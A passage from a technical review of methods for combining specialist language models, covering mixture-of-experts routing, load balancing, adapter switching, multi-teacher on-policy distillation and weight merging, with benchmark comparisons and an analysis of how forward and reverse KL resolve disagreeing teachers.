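A *dense* model uses all its weights for every token. Branch-Train-MiX clearly beat the dense model, but it also used 11.1 billion parameters per token instead of 6.7 billion, so the comparison is partly one of size. Its lead over the MoE trained jointly with similar compute was only 0.6 points. The main advantage was that separate training runs need little communication between machines, which let the team process twice as much data with slightly less compute.

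Branch-Train-Merge lost skill even though it left its specialists' weights intact. A version that used only one specialist per input scored 21.3 in mathematics, while the mathematics specialist scored 29.2. That version didn't average outputs, so the router probably sent many questions to the wrong specialist.

### Specialists that never share data

Branch-Train-MiX needs everyone's data in one place for the final training. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), removes that requirement so that organisations can contribute specialists without sharing their documents. Each contributor starts from the same public model and trains one new set of feed-forward networks beside the public ones. The public feed-forward networks, attention and other shared layers stay frozen, so no layers need averaging afterwards.

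The router is also built from separate pieces, with each contributor supplying one row of its weight matrix. The row starts as an average numerical summary of that contributor's documents and is then trained on them. Each row is trained only against the public model's row, so the mathematics and code rows are never trained against each other. Adding a negative bias to each specialist's score compensates for this and raised the average by 0.9 points. The team can also tune the router afterwards on public documents that resemble the private ones.

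| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Average of eight groups of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 8.1 | 1.0 | 36.9 |
| Specialist in that domain | 50.4 | 22.4 | – |
| Branch-Train-Merge | 21.2 | 22.3 | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo, no router tuning | 51.5 | 18.2 | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo, tuned router | 50.7 | 17.3 | 47.8 |
| Jointly trained MoE, same compute | 49.4 | 22.2 | 46.3 |
| Jointly trained MoE, same data | 53.4 | 27.0 | 51.5 |

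Without the frozen public model as a common anchor, the average was only 38.8. FlexOlmo kept the mathematics skill but lost some of the coding skill, and a larger test with eight datasets showed the same coding loss. Joint training on the same data did better in every group of tests, though it took twice the compute.

In a separate comparison, the team added mathematics and code specialists to an early version of the dense model OLMo-2 7B. The resulting FlexOlmo model averaged 52.8, while the released dense model averaged 49.8 after the same amount of further training compute. FlexOlmo needed 2.5 times as much computation to produce each token.

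### Adding reinforcement learning

Freezing the shared layers works less well when specialists are trained with RL. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) found that mathematics rewards stayed flat when those layers were frozen. A tool-use specialist had to learn new tokens that mark tool calls, so it scored 20.3 with frozen embeddings, compared with 46.4 when the embeddings could change.

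Their method, BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route), therefore unfreezes the shared layers in stages. They stay frozen while a specialist trains on large amounts of domain text. The embeddings and output layer are trained during supervised fine-tuning, and all the shared layers are trained during RL. BAR then averages the shared layers across specialists, keeps their feed-forward networks separate, and trains only the router, using 5% of the fine-tuning examples. Each layer also keeps the original model's feed-forward network as an anchor.

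| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Tool use | Safety | Chat | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model, 7B | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 | 48.9 | 31.3 |
| Specialist in that domain | 55.8 | 50.4 | 46.4 | 94.6 | – | – |
| BAR | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 | 38.7 | 49.1 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 62.1 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 93.9 | 36.4 | 46.7 |
| Best weight average | 32.9 | 25.1 | 19.7 | 78.5 | 42.6 | 36.9 |
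| Dense model, repeated post-training | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 | 43.9 | 47.8 |
| Dense model, full retraining | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 | 43.2 | 50.5 |

The overall score also includes knowledge and reasoning. BAR kept almost all of its four specialists' gains, with an average recovery rate of 0.99. The specialists are also easy to replace. Swapping in a better coding specialist and retraining the router raised the coding score by 16.5 points and changed every other category by less than 2 points.

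The chat score fell by 10 points under BAR, the exception to the paper's claim that the method doesn't degrade existing domains. Both retrained dense models did better on chat. Most of the loss happened before the merge, since the four specialists scored only 38.1 to 42.5 on chat. The frozen anchor kept the original feed-forward networks but didn't restore the skill. Routing can keep specialists from damaging each other, but the merged model can still lack skills that each specialist forgot during its own training.

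BAR also relies less on choosing between experts than its name suggests, because in the main results all five MoE experts process every token and the router only weights their outputs. With two experts active, the mathematics score fell to 23.4, about the initial model's level, while safety stayed at 91.9. Four active experts were enough for an overall score of 48.2.

Other teams are trying to make the router's choice more reliable. *Upcycling Language Models for Multiple Specialized Domains* (2026) trains the router on domain labels before training the specialised parts. For a mathematics token, the loss is $-\log(1 - p_{\text{irr}})$, where $p_{\text{irr}}$ is the total probability the router gives to irrelevant MoE experts. If the router gives mathematics 0.5, general language 0.3 and code 0.2, only the 0.2 for code adds to the loss, so mathematics and general language can share the token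 freely. *DivMoE* (2026) divides several dense specialists into smaller MoE experts and builds the separation between domains into the router's structure. In its experiments, small MoE experts without this diversity of domains collapsed.

### Balance against specialisation

A router left alone may send nearly everything to a few favourites. The others then get too little training to improve, so the router continues to ignore them. Developers usually prevent this with a *load-balancing loss*:

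$$L_{\text{balance}} = n \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i P_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that MoE expert $i$ receives and $P_i$ is its average router probability. With four MoE experts, the loss is 1 if all get equal shares and 4 if one gets everything.

Training a network to use its specialists equally can work against specialisation. In Sukhbaatar and colleagues' shorter test runs without a balancing loss, the network relied mostly on the mathematics specialist and hardly used the code specialist. Adding the loss brought the code specialist back into use and raised one coding score from 19.5 to 27.4, but a mathematics score fell from 34.6 to 29.8. The average over five tests hardly changed (34.6 without the loss and 34.7 with it).

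The number of tokens over which the trainer measures balance also matters. *Demons in the Detail* (2025) explains that trainers often compute the balancing loss separately for each small group of texts. If a group contains only code, the loss pushes code towards all the MoE experts, so none can specialise in it. Measuring balance over a much larger, mixed batch lets code use some MoE experts heavily as long as other subjects use the rest. EMO needed this change for stable training. According to *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), the Qwen3 models also balance over the whole batch.

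DeepSeek-V3 instead adjusts a bias on each MoE expert's routing score. If two experts have scores of 2.0 and 1.8 and the first is overloaded, a bias of −0.3 lowers its score to 1.7, so the router selects the second. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) notes that this shifts load between experts without adding a gradient that could conflict with the main task.

Beam's developers used such biases together with a balancing loss during pretraining. By the end, the busiest MoE expert handled only 1.04 times its equal share. The next stage of training contained more science and code, and the team found that enforcing balance in the same way could hinder specialisation and lower overall performance. They switched off the balancing loss, the bias updates and a penalty on large router scores, and the router stayed stable with ordinary training. *Beam Model Technical Report*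 gives no scores for this comparison, but the finding fits the explanation in *Demons in the Detail*. When the data shifts towards a few subjects, using every MoE expert equally means spreading those subjects across all of them.

### Prompts that need two skills

Choosing one specialist per prompt fails when the prompt needs two. *MoLoRA* (2026) gives the example of a request for Python code that solves a differential equation. It instead chooses among several *adapters* for each token. Adapters are small sets of extra weights that modify one shared model, and the ones here are trained with LoRA. Mathematical tokens can then use one adapter and code tokens another.

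A model with access to two skills may still fail to combine them. *Position* (2025) tested adapters that had each learned one step of a two-step question. For example, one adapter might be trained on where a person works, and another on where that person's employer is based. Routing between them answered the combined question reliably only if their training had included worked examples of two-step reasoning, though these could be about unrelated facts.

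Agents can also switch adapters mid-task. *Agents unlock new capabilities through Switching LoRA Adapters as a Tool (SLAaaT)* (2026) tested this with one adapter for an invented data format, Fauxjson, and another for an invented programming language, Fauxthon. A single fused adapter did best when the researchers tested each skill outside agent tasks, but it failed every agent task. Switching by a fixed rule solved 8 of 50 tasks that needed both skills. The adapters had solved 18 and 30 of 50 on the separate parts, so if errors were independent, about 11 successes would be expected (0.36 × 0.60 × 50). Switching itself therefore added few failures, and most came from needing two unreliable steps to both succeed.

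*New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write* (2026) proposes a one-way connection between adapters, so that a new skill can use what the old ones compute but can't change it. Adding skills one at a time this way beat the best published methods for combining the same adapters by more than 20 points on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and by more than 7 on a set of specialised domains.

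### When the router chooses badly

Routing whole prompts avoids interference between weights, but a classification mistake sends the whole prompt to the wrong specialist. Shi and colleagues used a language model to route prompts among their own specialists. The mathematics specialist scored 50.4 on its own, while the routed system scored 41.5 on mathematics with one classifier and 21.5 with another.

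Purpose-built routers don't clearly solve the problem. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared routing methods on more than 400,000 examples from 21 datasets and 33 models. Most performed about equally well, and several recent ones, including commercial products, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. All fell far short of a perfect router, mainly because they failed to pick the model that could answer. The benchmark used general models, and the strengths of specialists trained from one checkpoint may be easier to tell apart.

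Unfamiliar prompts are even harder to route. Many routers look for similar past prompts and choose the model that did best on them. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) found that a new kind of prompt can resemble a familiar one in topic or format but need a different model. On such prompts, choosing by similarity did no better than always using the single best model.

The same question applies to adapter routers. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026) compares methods that choose among 48 adapters. Some match the prompt with each adapter's training data, while others examine the adapter's weights. Methods that use the weights can work without the training data, which may be unavailable when other people trained the adapters.

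### Memory, and MoE students

Routing requires keeping every specialist's weights available, even those a given token doesn't use. The version of FlexOlmo with eight MoE experts per layer has 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are used for each token. At 16 bits per parameter, its weights take up 74 gigabytes, compared with 14 for the 7-billion-parameter public model. BAR also grows with each added specialist.

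*FlexMoRE* (Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reduced the storage FlexOlmo needs by keeping most of its MoE experts as compressed differences from the public one. A change to a matrix of 4,000 by 10,000 weights has 40 million entries. Approximating it as the product of two thin matrices of *rank* 64 takes 896,000. Compression cut the model from 33.27 billion parameters to 10.75 billion, and its average score rose from 45.46 to 47.18. Pirchert and colleagues chose the ranks using scores on the same benchmarks, so selection may explain part of the rise. Experts needed higher ranks for reasoning tests than for knowledge tests, which suggests that some specialists compress less well than others.

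Routing and distillation also work together. Beam and other distilled models of 2026, such as DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, are MoE models. Each specialist used to train them is a further-trained version of the whole network, including every MoE expert. Distillation combines the specialists' skills in one network, and the router then selects which experts process each token.

Beam's developers froze the router during the agentic specialist's RL, but its choice of MoE experts could still change because training altered the representations that entered it. Tiny numerical differences between the software that generated answers and the software that trained on them could also change the choice. The team therefore recorded which MoE experts processed each token during generation and reused those choices during training. This kept generation and training consistent, but it did not reserve any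 MoE experts for a particular skill.

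## Which method keeps most of the specialists' skills, and at what cost?

Published comparisons rank the methods very differently. Plain MOPD came first in one study, tied with much cheaper fine-tuning in another and lost to a weight merge in a third. The costs below exclude training the specialists, which every method except joint and sequential RL requires.

| Setting | Method | Recovery | Cost of combining |
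|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues: 30B model; mathematics, instruction following, software | MOPD | 94% | 25,000–30,000 answers per domain to level off, in two domains |
| | Joint RL | 88% | 150,000–180,000 answers per domain |
| | Task arithmetic | 86% | No training |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 82% | Not reported |
| | Sequential RL | 78% | 150,000–175,000 answers per domain |
| | Plain average | 33% | No training |
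| *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*: 8B model; mathematics, instruction following, databases | MOPD | 97.9% | 383 GPU-hours |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 98.2% | 26 GPU-hours |
| | Joint RL | 102.3% | Not reported |
| | Best merge | 98.9% | Minutes of CPU time, plus tests on GPUs |
| Same study, 8B model; three agent tasks | MOPD | 99.3% | 416 GPU-hours |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 99.0% | 18 GPU-hours |
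| | Best merge | 99.0% | Minutes of CPU time, plus tests on GPUs |
| Liang and colleagues: 35B model; six specialists far from the checkpoint | Merged start, MOPD and repair | 97.0% | 585 GPU-hours |
| | Best merge | 42.3% | No training |
| | Plain MOPD | 30.0% | As many updates as the full recipe |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 10.7% | As many updates as the full recipe |
| Kim and colleagues: 4B model; five specialists | MOPD with repeated merging | 86.9% | 100 updates |
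| | Plain MOPD | 42.8% | 100 updates |

### Xiaomi's comparison

In Ma and colleagues' comparison, MOPD did well in every domain, keeping between 91% and 95% of each specialist's gain, while joint RL kept between 84% and 91%. Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers kept the whole gain in instruction following but only 65% in software engineering. Exposure bias could explain that loss, since software tasks ran to as many as 50 turns.

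Sequential RL trained instruction following, then mathematics, then software. It kept 98% of the gain in instruction following but only 57% in mathematics, where accuracy fell during the software stage. The two merges used the same specialists and needed no training, yet one recovered 86% and the other 33%. Task arithmetic kept all of the gain in instruction following and 73% in mathematics.

MOPD's lead over joint RL is small. In software, it is 8 of 500 tasks. The paper also gives no learning rate for the fine-tuning baseline and no coefficients for the merges, so readers can't tell how carefully the team tuned either method.

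MOPD needed far fewer training answers than joint RL, but training each specialist had already taken 150,000 to 175,000. MOPD therefore saves training answers only for a developer who already has the specialists or wants to replace just one of them.

Ma and colleagues also used MOPD on MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters. The student beat its specialists on five of seven benchmarks, by 0.2 to 1.8 points, and fell 2.2 and 0.8 points short on the other two. Ma and colleagues report no results for other methods at that scale.

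### Tuning each method separately

Researchers at Apple and Duke University suspected that weak baselines explained much of MOPD's advantage. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* describes their experiments with four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, they trained RL specialists and combined them in two sets of three. One set covered mathematics, instruction following and database queries. The other covered agent tasks: household chores in a text world, online shopping and database queries.

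The comparison covered MOPD, supervised fine-tuning on the specialists' successful answers, and two other kinds of distillation. Soft-label distillation uses the same answers as fine-tuning, but trains the student to match the specialist's probabilities for every possible next token. In offline MOPD, the student writes each reply, but the earlier turns of the task come from a recording of the specialist, so training needs no live tools or environments.

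The team tried up to five learning rates, or step sizes, for each combination of method, model and set of specialists, and used separate validation data to choose among them. The best rates for supervised fine-tuning and soft-label distillation were about five times those for the two MOPD methods, so using one rate for all the methods would have put some at a disadvantage.

After this tuning, no method was consistently best. For any one model, the four recovery rates differed by at most 3.5 percentage points with the mixed set and 4.6 with the agent set. On benchmarks outside the specialists' domains, students lost an average of 2.5 points with MOPD and 3.6 with supervised fine-tuning, while joint RL lost 1.1.

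The methods differed much more in how much compute they used. On the 8-billion-parameter model, MOPD took 14.8 times as many GPU-hours as supervised fine-tuning with the mixed set and 23.1 times as many with the agent set. Generating the student's answers took up at least 86.5% of each training step.

These ratios exclude the GPU time used to generate the specialists' answers, which was 14 hours for the mixed set and 45 for the agent set. Including it in fine-tuning's total lowers the ratios to 9.7 and 6.6. But developers can reuse the answers, so even five fine-tuning runs at different learning rates would use less GPU time than one MOPD run.

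The researchers also give a theoretical reason why training on the specialists' text can be enough. Let $L$ be the KL divergence between specialist and student over whole answers, which is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. Their success rates can then differ by at most

$$\sqrt{L/2}.$$

If $L$ is 0.02, the gap is at most 10 percentage points, but for a 1,000-token answer this allows an average divergence of only 0.00002 per token. Xiaomi's mathematics specialist and student started at about 0.04 per token, which would give a limit of 450 percentage points for an answer of that length. Success rates can't differ by more than 100 points, so this limit is uninformative. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence than the bound.

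Merging recovered more of the specialists' gains on the largest model (99.0%, averaged over the mixed and agent sets) than on the smallest (87.3%). The choice of specialists also mattered. With the 3-billion-parameter model, merging recovered 99.7% of the mixed set's gain but only 77.6% of the agent set's.

Finding a good merge took between 6 and 64 attempts per case. On the 8-billion-parameter model, a plain average of the mixed specialists recovered 54% on the validation data, while the chosen merge recovered 106%. Small changes to a merge could also sharply reduce recovery. Raising the mathematics coefficient from 1.3 to 1.6, with the other two fixed at 0.7, lowered mathematics recovery from 83% to −118%.

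### Re-testing four earlier results

The same team repeated four published comparisons in which on-policy distillation had beaten supervised fine-tuning. They tuned the learning rates and trained the fine-tuning baseline only on teacher answers that were correct. The advantage of on-policy distillation shrank every time:

- In *Open-MOPD*, it fell from 5.5 points to 0.5. The published fine-tuning score was that of the shared checkpoint, which had never learned from the specialists. The original gap therefore showed what distillation added, rather than whether on-policy training was better.
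- In SKD, a study of school mathematics, it fell from 6.6 points to 2.8. The original code had trained the fine-tuned model to reproduce the questions as well as the answers, and used one learning rate for both methods.
- In TCOD, a study of household tasks, it fell from 34.3 points to 2.8. The new baseline learned from every action in an episode, whereas the software's default setting uses only the last message. Even before tuning, it scored 65.7, compared with the published 28.8.
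- In ReOPD, a study of mathematics with a Python tool, it fell from 6.0 points to 0.1. The tuned learning rate for fine-tuning was a fifth of the published one.

On-policy distillation still came out ahead in all four studies. Every team except SKD's chose settings using the same benchmarks it reported, which may inflate the tuned scores. Only *Open-MOPD* combined several specialists, while the other three studies distilled one larger teacher into a smaller student.

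Removing wrong answers matters mainly for off-policy training. In the main experiments on the 8-billion-parameter model, it raised the recovery rate by 6.5 to 7.0 percentage points for fine-tuning, but by only 0.5 to 1.6 for the two MOPD methods. This makes sense because fine-tuning copies the specialist's mistakes, while MOPD takes only the prompts from the recorded data and has the student write new answers.

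### Specialists far from the checkpoint

Liang and colleagues used *token overlap* to measure how far the specialists at Kuaishou had moved from the student. At each point in the student's answer, they listed the student's 32 most likely next tokens and the specialist's. If 24 tokens appear on both lists, the overlap is 75%. At the start, the overlap ranged from 69% for general reasoning to 86% for perception.

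When the overlap is low, the specialist assigns high probability to tokens that the student considers unlikely. The student rarely generates those tokens, so it has few chances to learn that they are better.

To increase the overlap, the team started distillation from an average of the student's weights and those of all six specialists. By itself, this average recovered only 24% of the specialists' gain, but it raised the overlap with every specialist by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points.

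A further experiment helps explain why merging alone did badly. The team gradually moved the student's weights towards each specialist's. For business understanding, most of the improvement came early. For general reasoning and agentic tasks, scores hardly rose, or fell, until the weights were close to the specialist's. Averaging moves the weights only a seventh of the way to each specialist, so it captures some skills and misses others.

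Distillation starting from the merged model recovered 91.3%. Removing the self-teacher, a frozen copy of the merged model, lowered recovery by 30.5 percentage points. With the self-teacher, the student's divergence from its starting point levelled off at about 0.12 instead of continuing to grow past 0.3. Doubling the self-teacher's weight lowered recovery by 9.0 points, and replacing reverse KL with forward KL caused the largest drop, 46.7 points. Letting the student practise again on questions it had failed raised recovery by 6.0 points.

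A short repair stage then raised recovery from 91.3% to 97.0%. General reasoning was furthest behind, so the team averaged the student with the general-reasoning specialist and distilled for ten more steps. The averaging reduced the overlap with the domain-reasoning specialist, so the team used that specialist as a teacher again too. A frozen copy of the student from before the repair protected the other four skills. Without the domain-reasoning specialist, total recovery would have fallen to 85.0%.

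The comparison with other methods is less convincing than the ablations. All the trained baselines used the full recipe's learning rate, although fine-tuning needed a higher rate than MOPD in the Apple and Duke experiments. Each merging method used one fixed setting. The scores of 10.7% for fine-tuning and 42.3% for the best merge are therefore probably too low.

Plain MOPD also differed from Xiaomi's version by averaging the loss over all tokens instead of within each answer first. That change alone lowered the result of the team's own method by 30.6 points, so the 30.0% is weak evidence of how Xiaomi's version would have done.

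The recovery rates also magnify small differences. The six specialists beat the student by only 3.57 points on average, so 10 percentage points of recovery correspond to 0.36 points on the benchmarks.

### Merging during distillation

Kim and colleagues at KAIST and Kakao combined specialists that had been trained in different ways. Plain MOPD recovered more than 90% of the gain from the finance and instruction-following specialists, which were trained with reinforcement learning. It recovered 25% of the gain from the law specialist and almost none from the medical and tool-use specialists, all three of which were trained with supervised fine-tuning.

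The IM-MOPD method starts from a plain average of the specialists and pauses distillation every 25 steps to test the student. For each domain with a recovery rate of 60% or less, it adds 0.3 times that specialist's task vector to the student's weights. On the 4-billion-parameter model, it did this for tool use at all three pauses, raising that specialist's total coefficient from 0.2 to 1.1, while finance stayed at 0.2.

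The timing of the merges mattered a lot. IM-MOPD recovered 86.9%, while adding the same total amounts before distillation recovered 79.0% and adding them afterwards recovered 23.3%. Distillation evidently repairs some of the damage that merging does.

A student's score before distillation did not reliably predict its score afterwards. In tool use, a student briefly fine-tuned on the specialists' answers started with a higher score than one of the merged students but finished with a lower one. To find out why, Kim and colleagues had specialists complete answers that a student had begun. In medicine and tool use, the specialists did better when a merged student had written the beginning than when the fine-tuned student had, even if the fine-tuned student scored as well or better by itself.

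Liang and colleagues tested their own recipe on the same five specialists and recovered 97.5%, compared with 94.1% for IM-MOPD. That 94.1% is higher than the original 86.9% almost entirely because the formula is different. Pooling the original scores before computing the rate, as Liang and colleagues do, gives 95.1%.

The results for plain MOPD conflict. With pooled scores, it recovered 39% in the original study and 71% in the repeat. Most of that difference came from tool use, where the student scored 7.9 in the original and 52.6 in the repeat. The repeat may have done better because it compared many tokens at each position, while the original used only the token that the student wrote. Supervised fine-tuning of the specialist can't fully explain why tool use failed to transfer.

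### Does RL produce better teachers?

The five specialists differed in subject as well as training. To separate the effects of these two differences, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of specialists in *TRAIN4MERGE* for three domains: operating a phone, solving geometry problems and finding items on a screen. In each pair, one specialist was trained through supervised fine-tuning and the other through RL. All six started from Qwen3.5-9B, and the two in each pair had similar scores.

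When each specialist taught its own student, the RL specialist produced the better student in all three domains. The largest difference was in operating a phone. The fine-tuned specialist completed 80 of 351 attempts and its student 70, while the RL specialist completed 82 and its student 85. The untrained model completed 62, so the students recovered 44% and 115% of their specialists' gains. These percentages are based on very few tasks, since the specialists gained only 18 and 20 successes.

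The RL specialists' advantage was smaller when one student learned from all three specialists. The student averaged 60.0 with the RL specialists and 59.0 with the fine-tuned ones, but did better at geometry with the fine-tuned ones. The recovery rates, 138% and 85% respectively, make the difference look larger, partly because the RL specialists had gained less to begin with.

The RL specialists' weights had moved 0.20 to 0.37 times as far from the checkpoint as those of the fine-tuned specialists. A third phone specialist, trained by fine-tuning and then RL, matched the RL specialist's score, but its weights had moved more than three times as far. Its student recovered 65%, which was between the results of the other two students. This supports the idea that staying closer to the checkpoint helps, although it is a single comparison.

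In two of the three domains, however, the RL specialists started with slightly less token overlap than the fine-tuned ones, but their overlap grew faster during distillation. Low initial overlap therefore does not by itself mean that a specialist will be hard to learn from.

### Do distance, tuning and size explain the disagreement?

Distance explains part of MOPD's uneven record. Plain MOPD recovered at least 94% with the RL specialists in the Xiaomi study and in the Apple and Duke study's 8-billion-parameter experiments. It did much worse with specialists that had undergone large-scale fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues' comparison shows the same pattern with the domain held fixed. But their more distant specialists still passed on 85% of their gain, so distance alone does not explain a result as low as 30%. The form of the loss and the lack of a self-teacher probably contributed.

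The distance between specialists should matter for merging too, since Fisher merging approximates MOPD only when they are close. But tuning affects both merging and supervised fine-tuning at least as strongly. In Xiaomi's study, two merges of the same three specialists differed by 53 percentage points. In the Apple and Duke experiments, changing only the learning rate moved fine-tuning's validation score by up to 11.3 points, a difference large enough to account for many of MOPD's published advantages.

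Model size explains less of the difference in results. Merging improved with size in the Apple and Duke study, but the models came from different families, and the much larger Kuaishou model gave worse results than any of them. MOPD and fine-tuning showed no clear trend with size between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters.

The size of the teacher relative to the student mattered. With larger specialists, the 1.7-billion-parameter student gained more agent skills from fine-tuning than from MOPD, but fine-tuning lowered its scores on other benchmarks by 14.8 points, compared with 3.3 for MOPD. A ranking based only on the specialists' domains would not show this loss.

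For RL specialists trained from the student's starting checkpoint, it makes sense to try a tuned merge first and fine-tuning on correct answers second, because both need much less compute than MOPD. For specialists further from that checkpoint, MOPD started from a merged model has the best results so far, but no study has yet compared a strong version of MOPD with carefully tuned merging and fine-tuning for these specialists.

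### What happens in a second round?

Ma and colleagues' second round of specialisation and merging raised the student's score from 0.937 to 0.986, measured against the original specialists. Repeated rounds could gradually weaken a model if each one lost some skill, but that did not happen here.

The second merge kept only 53% of the new specialists' improvement (0.049 of 0.093), compared with 94% in the first round. With the new specialists, the score would have been 1.030. The student still improved because the new specialists had gained more than the merge lost.

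Software engineering had neither a new specialist nor any training prompts in the second round. Its score fell from 50.4 to 50.2, or one task in 500. That is too small a drop to count as forgetting, and two rounds are too few to show whether an untrained skill would decline over ten rounds.

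## What does the student learn when two teachers disagree on the same prompt?

Most of the experiments above gave each prompt a single teacher. Suppose instead that a safety specialist (teacher A) and a helpfulness specialist (teacher B) both score the student's reply to a question about picking locks. For simplicity, each reply is a single choice between refusing, complying and giving partial help. Teacher A refuses with probability 0.90, complies with 0.01 and gives partial help with 0.09. Teacher B refuses with probability 0.01, complies with 0.90 and gives partial help with 0.09. No student can match both teachers, and what it learns depends on the direction of the KL divergence.

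### Two kinds of average

Let $q_k(v)$ be teacher $k$'s probability for reply $v$, and $p(v)$ the student's. The teachers' weights, $w_k$, add up to 1. With forward KL, the combined loss is

$$\sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{KL}(q_k \,\|\, p) = \text{constant} - \sum_v m(v)\log p(v), \qquad m(v) = \sum_k w_k\, q_k(v).$$

The constant depends only on the teachers. The other term is lowest at $p = m$, so the student learns the *arithmetic mixture*, the weighted average of the teachers' probabilities.

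Reverse KL averages the logarithms of those probabilities instead:

$$\sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q_k) = \sum_v p(v)\log p(v) - \sum_v p(v) \sum_k w_k \log q_k(v).$$

The inner sum is the logarithm of a product. As Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Distill What You Trust*, show, the whole expression therefore equals

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, g) - \log Z, \qquad g(v) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_k q_k(v)^{w_k},$$

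where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The minimum is at $p = g$, the normalised *geometric mean*.

With equal weights, the product for refusing is √(0.90 × 0.01) = 0.095. Complying gives the same value, and partial help gives √(0.09 × 0.09) = 0.09. Dividing each by their sum, 0.28, gives the last row of this table:

| | Refuse | Comply | Partial help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
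| Teacher B | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Arithmetic mixture (forward KL) | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.09 |
| Geometric mean (reverse KL) | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

A student trained with forward KL answers sometimes like one teacher and sometimes like the other, so two people who ask the same question may get opposite answers. Reverse KL more than triples the share of partial help, far above what either teacher gives. It heavily penalises any reply that one of the teachers almost never gives, which leaves only partial help. That might be sensible for some requests and useless or dangerous for others, but the loss does not distinguish between them.

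*Multi-Teacher Ensemble Distillation* (2026) proves that the forward KL to a combined target is never larger than the weighted sum of the separate teacher losses, and infers that training on the combined target avoids conflicting pressures. But when that target is the arithmetic mixture of the teachers, the difference between the two losses is the same for every student, so their gradients are identical and the student learns the same thing from either one.

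*DemoPSD* (2026) prefers the geometric mean, in a method that combines a better-informed teacher with the student. One reason it gives is that a token gets much probability only if both models support it, which fits the table. Another is that an arithmetic mixture of two different peaks is too diffuse, but in the table the geometric mean is almost uniform and more diffuse than the mixture.

The geometric mean also gives more weight to the more confident teacher. Suppose there are only two replies, and A refuses with probability 0.99 while B refuses with probability 0.30. The arithmetic mixture refuses with probability 0.645 and the geometric mean with 0.87. If A's probability rises to 0.9999, the arithmetic mixture rises only to 0.65, but the geometric mean rises to 0.985. A specialist can therefore gain influence by assigning more extreme probabilities, even if it is no more accurate.

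Picking one of the two teachers at random for each attempt, as Beam's developers did for some tasks, doesn't avoid this, because the loss averaged over many attempts is the same weighted sum, with each teacher weighted one half.

### Does reverse KL pick a side?

*Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation* (2026) describes reverse KL's tendency to concentrate a student on the target's main answers, which is known as *mode-seeking*. This tendency does not make the student copy either A or B in the three-reply example, because copying A exactly gives an average reverse KL of 2.00, while the geometric mean gives only 1.27.

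Picking one peak is the best solution only when the student is too limited to match the target. Suppose replies differ only in their level of detail, measured on a numerical scale. The target is an equal mix of two bell curves centred on −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1, but the student can produce only one bell curve. Minimizing forward KL produces a wide curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 3.2, while minimizing reverse KL produces a curve on one of the peaks. A student able to produce two peaks would match the target under either loss.

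If each peak belongs to a separate teacher and the loss adds up two reverse KLs, even the limited student settles between the teachers rather than picking a side. The geometric mean of the two bell curves is a single bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, which the student can match exactly. The student then gives a medium amount of detail nearly every time, which neither teacher would normally do.

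A capable student may still seem to favor one teacher if training stops early. If the student initially complies only once in a thousand attempts, on-policy distillation gives teacher B few compliant replies to reinforce. The apparent preference then comes from slow learning and isn't built into the loss.

The choice between forward and reverse losses matters much less when each domain has one teacher. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* notes that if the student can match each teacher, both kinds of loss can reach zero on a single domain. The losses have different minima only when two teachers disagree about the same prompt, which makes zero loss impossible.

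### One teacher per prompt

*Hard routing*, the usual form of MOPD, gives one teacher a weight of 1 on each prompt and the others 0. This leaves no conflict in the objective, because a large enough student can follow the assigned teacher on every prompt. Whoever writes the routing labels therefore chooses which teacher the student follows when two disagree. An engineer who files questions about locks under "safety" has chosen the safety teacher's refusal, perhaps without looking at what the other specialist would answer.

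The student never sees the labels, however. If similar questions carry different labels and nothing in the wording explains why, the student is again trained on a weighted sum, with the label shares as weights. Suppose 70% of the lock-picking questions go to A and 30% to B. Under reverse KL, the loss is lowest when the student refuses 64% of the time, gives partial help 25% of the time and complies 11% of the time. A new question that fits no label had no teacher, so the student will probably treat it like the training prompts it most resembles. A request to open one's own shed could be treated like a burglary question or a home repair question, depending on its wording.

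Sun and colleagues measured how much skill is lost by averaging teachers when clear labels are available. They used the mathematics, coding and instruction-following specialists from *Open-MOPD* and 7,458 prompts that each needed one skill. The student's overall score rose from 24.89 to 30.18 with hard routing and to 27.95 when all three teachers had equal weight. The specialists averaged 30.52 in their own domains, so hard routing closed 94% of the gap between student and specialists, and equal weighting closed 54%. The loss from averaging is surprisingly large for capability specialists that rarely contradict each other, and it fits *Open-MOPD*'s finding that a consensus target lowered scores.

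But 72% of the prompts in the team's second set combined two skills, such as solving a mathematics problem and following a rule about the format of the answer. A single label for such a prompt would leave out one of the two relevant specialists.

### Choosing a teacher at every token

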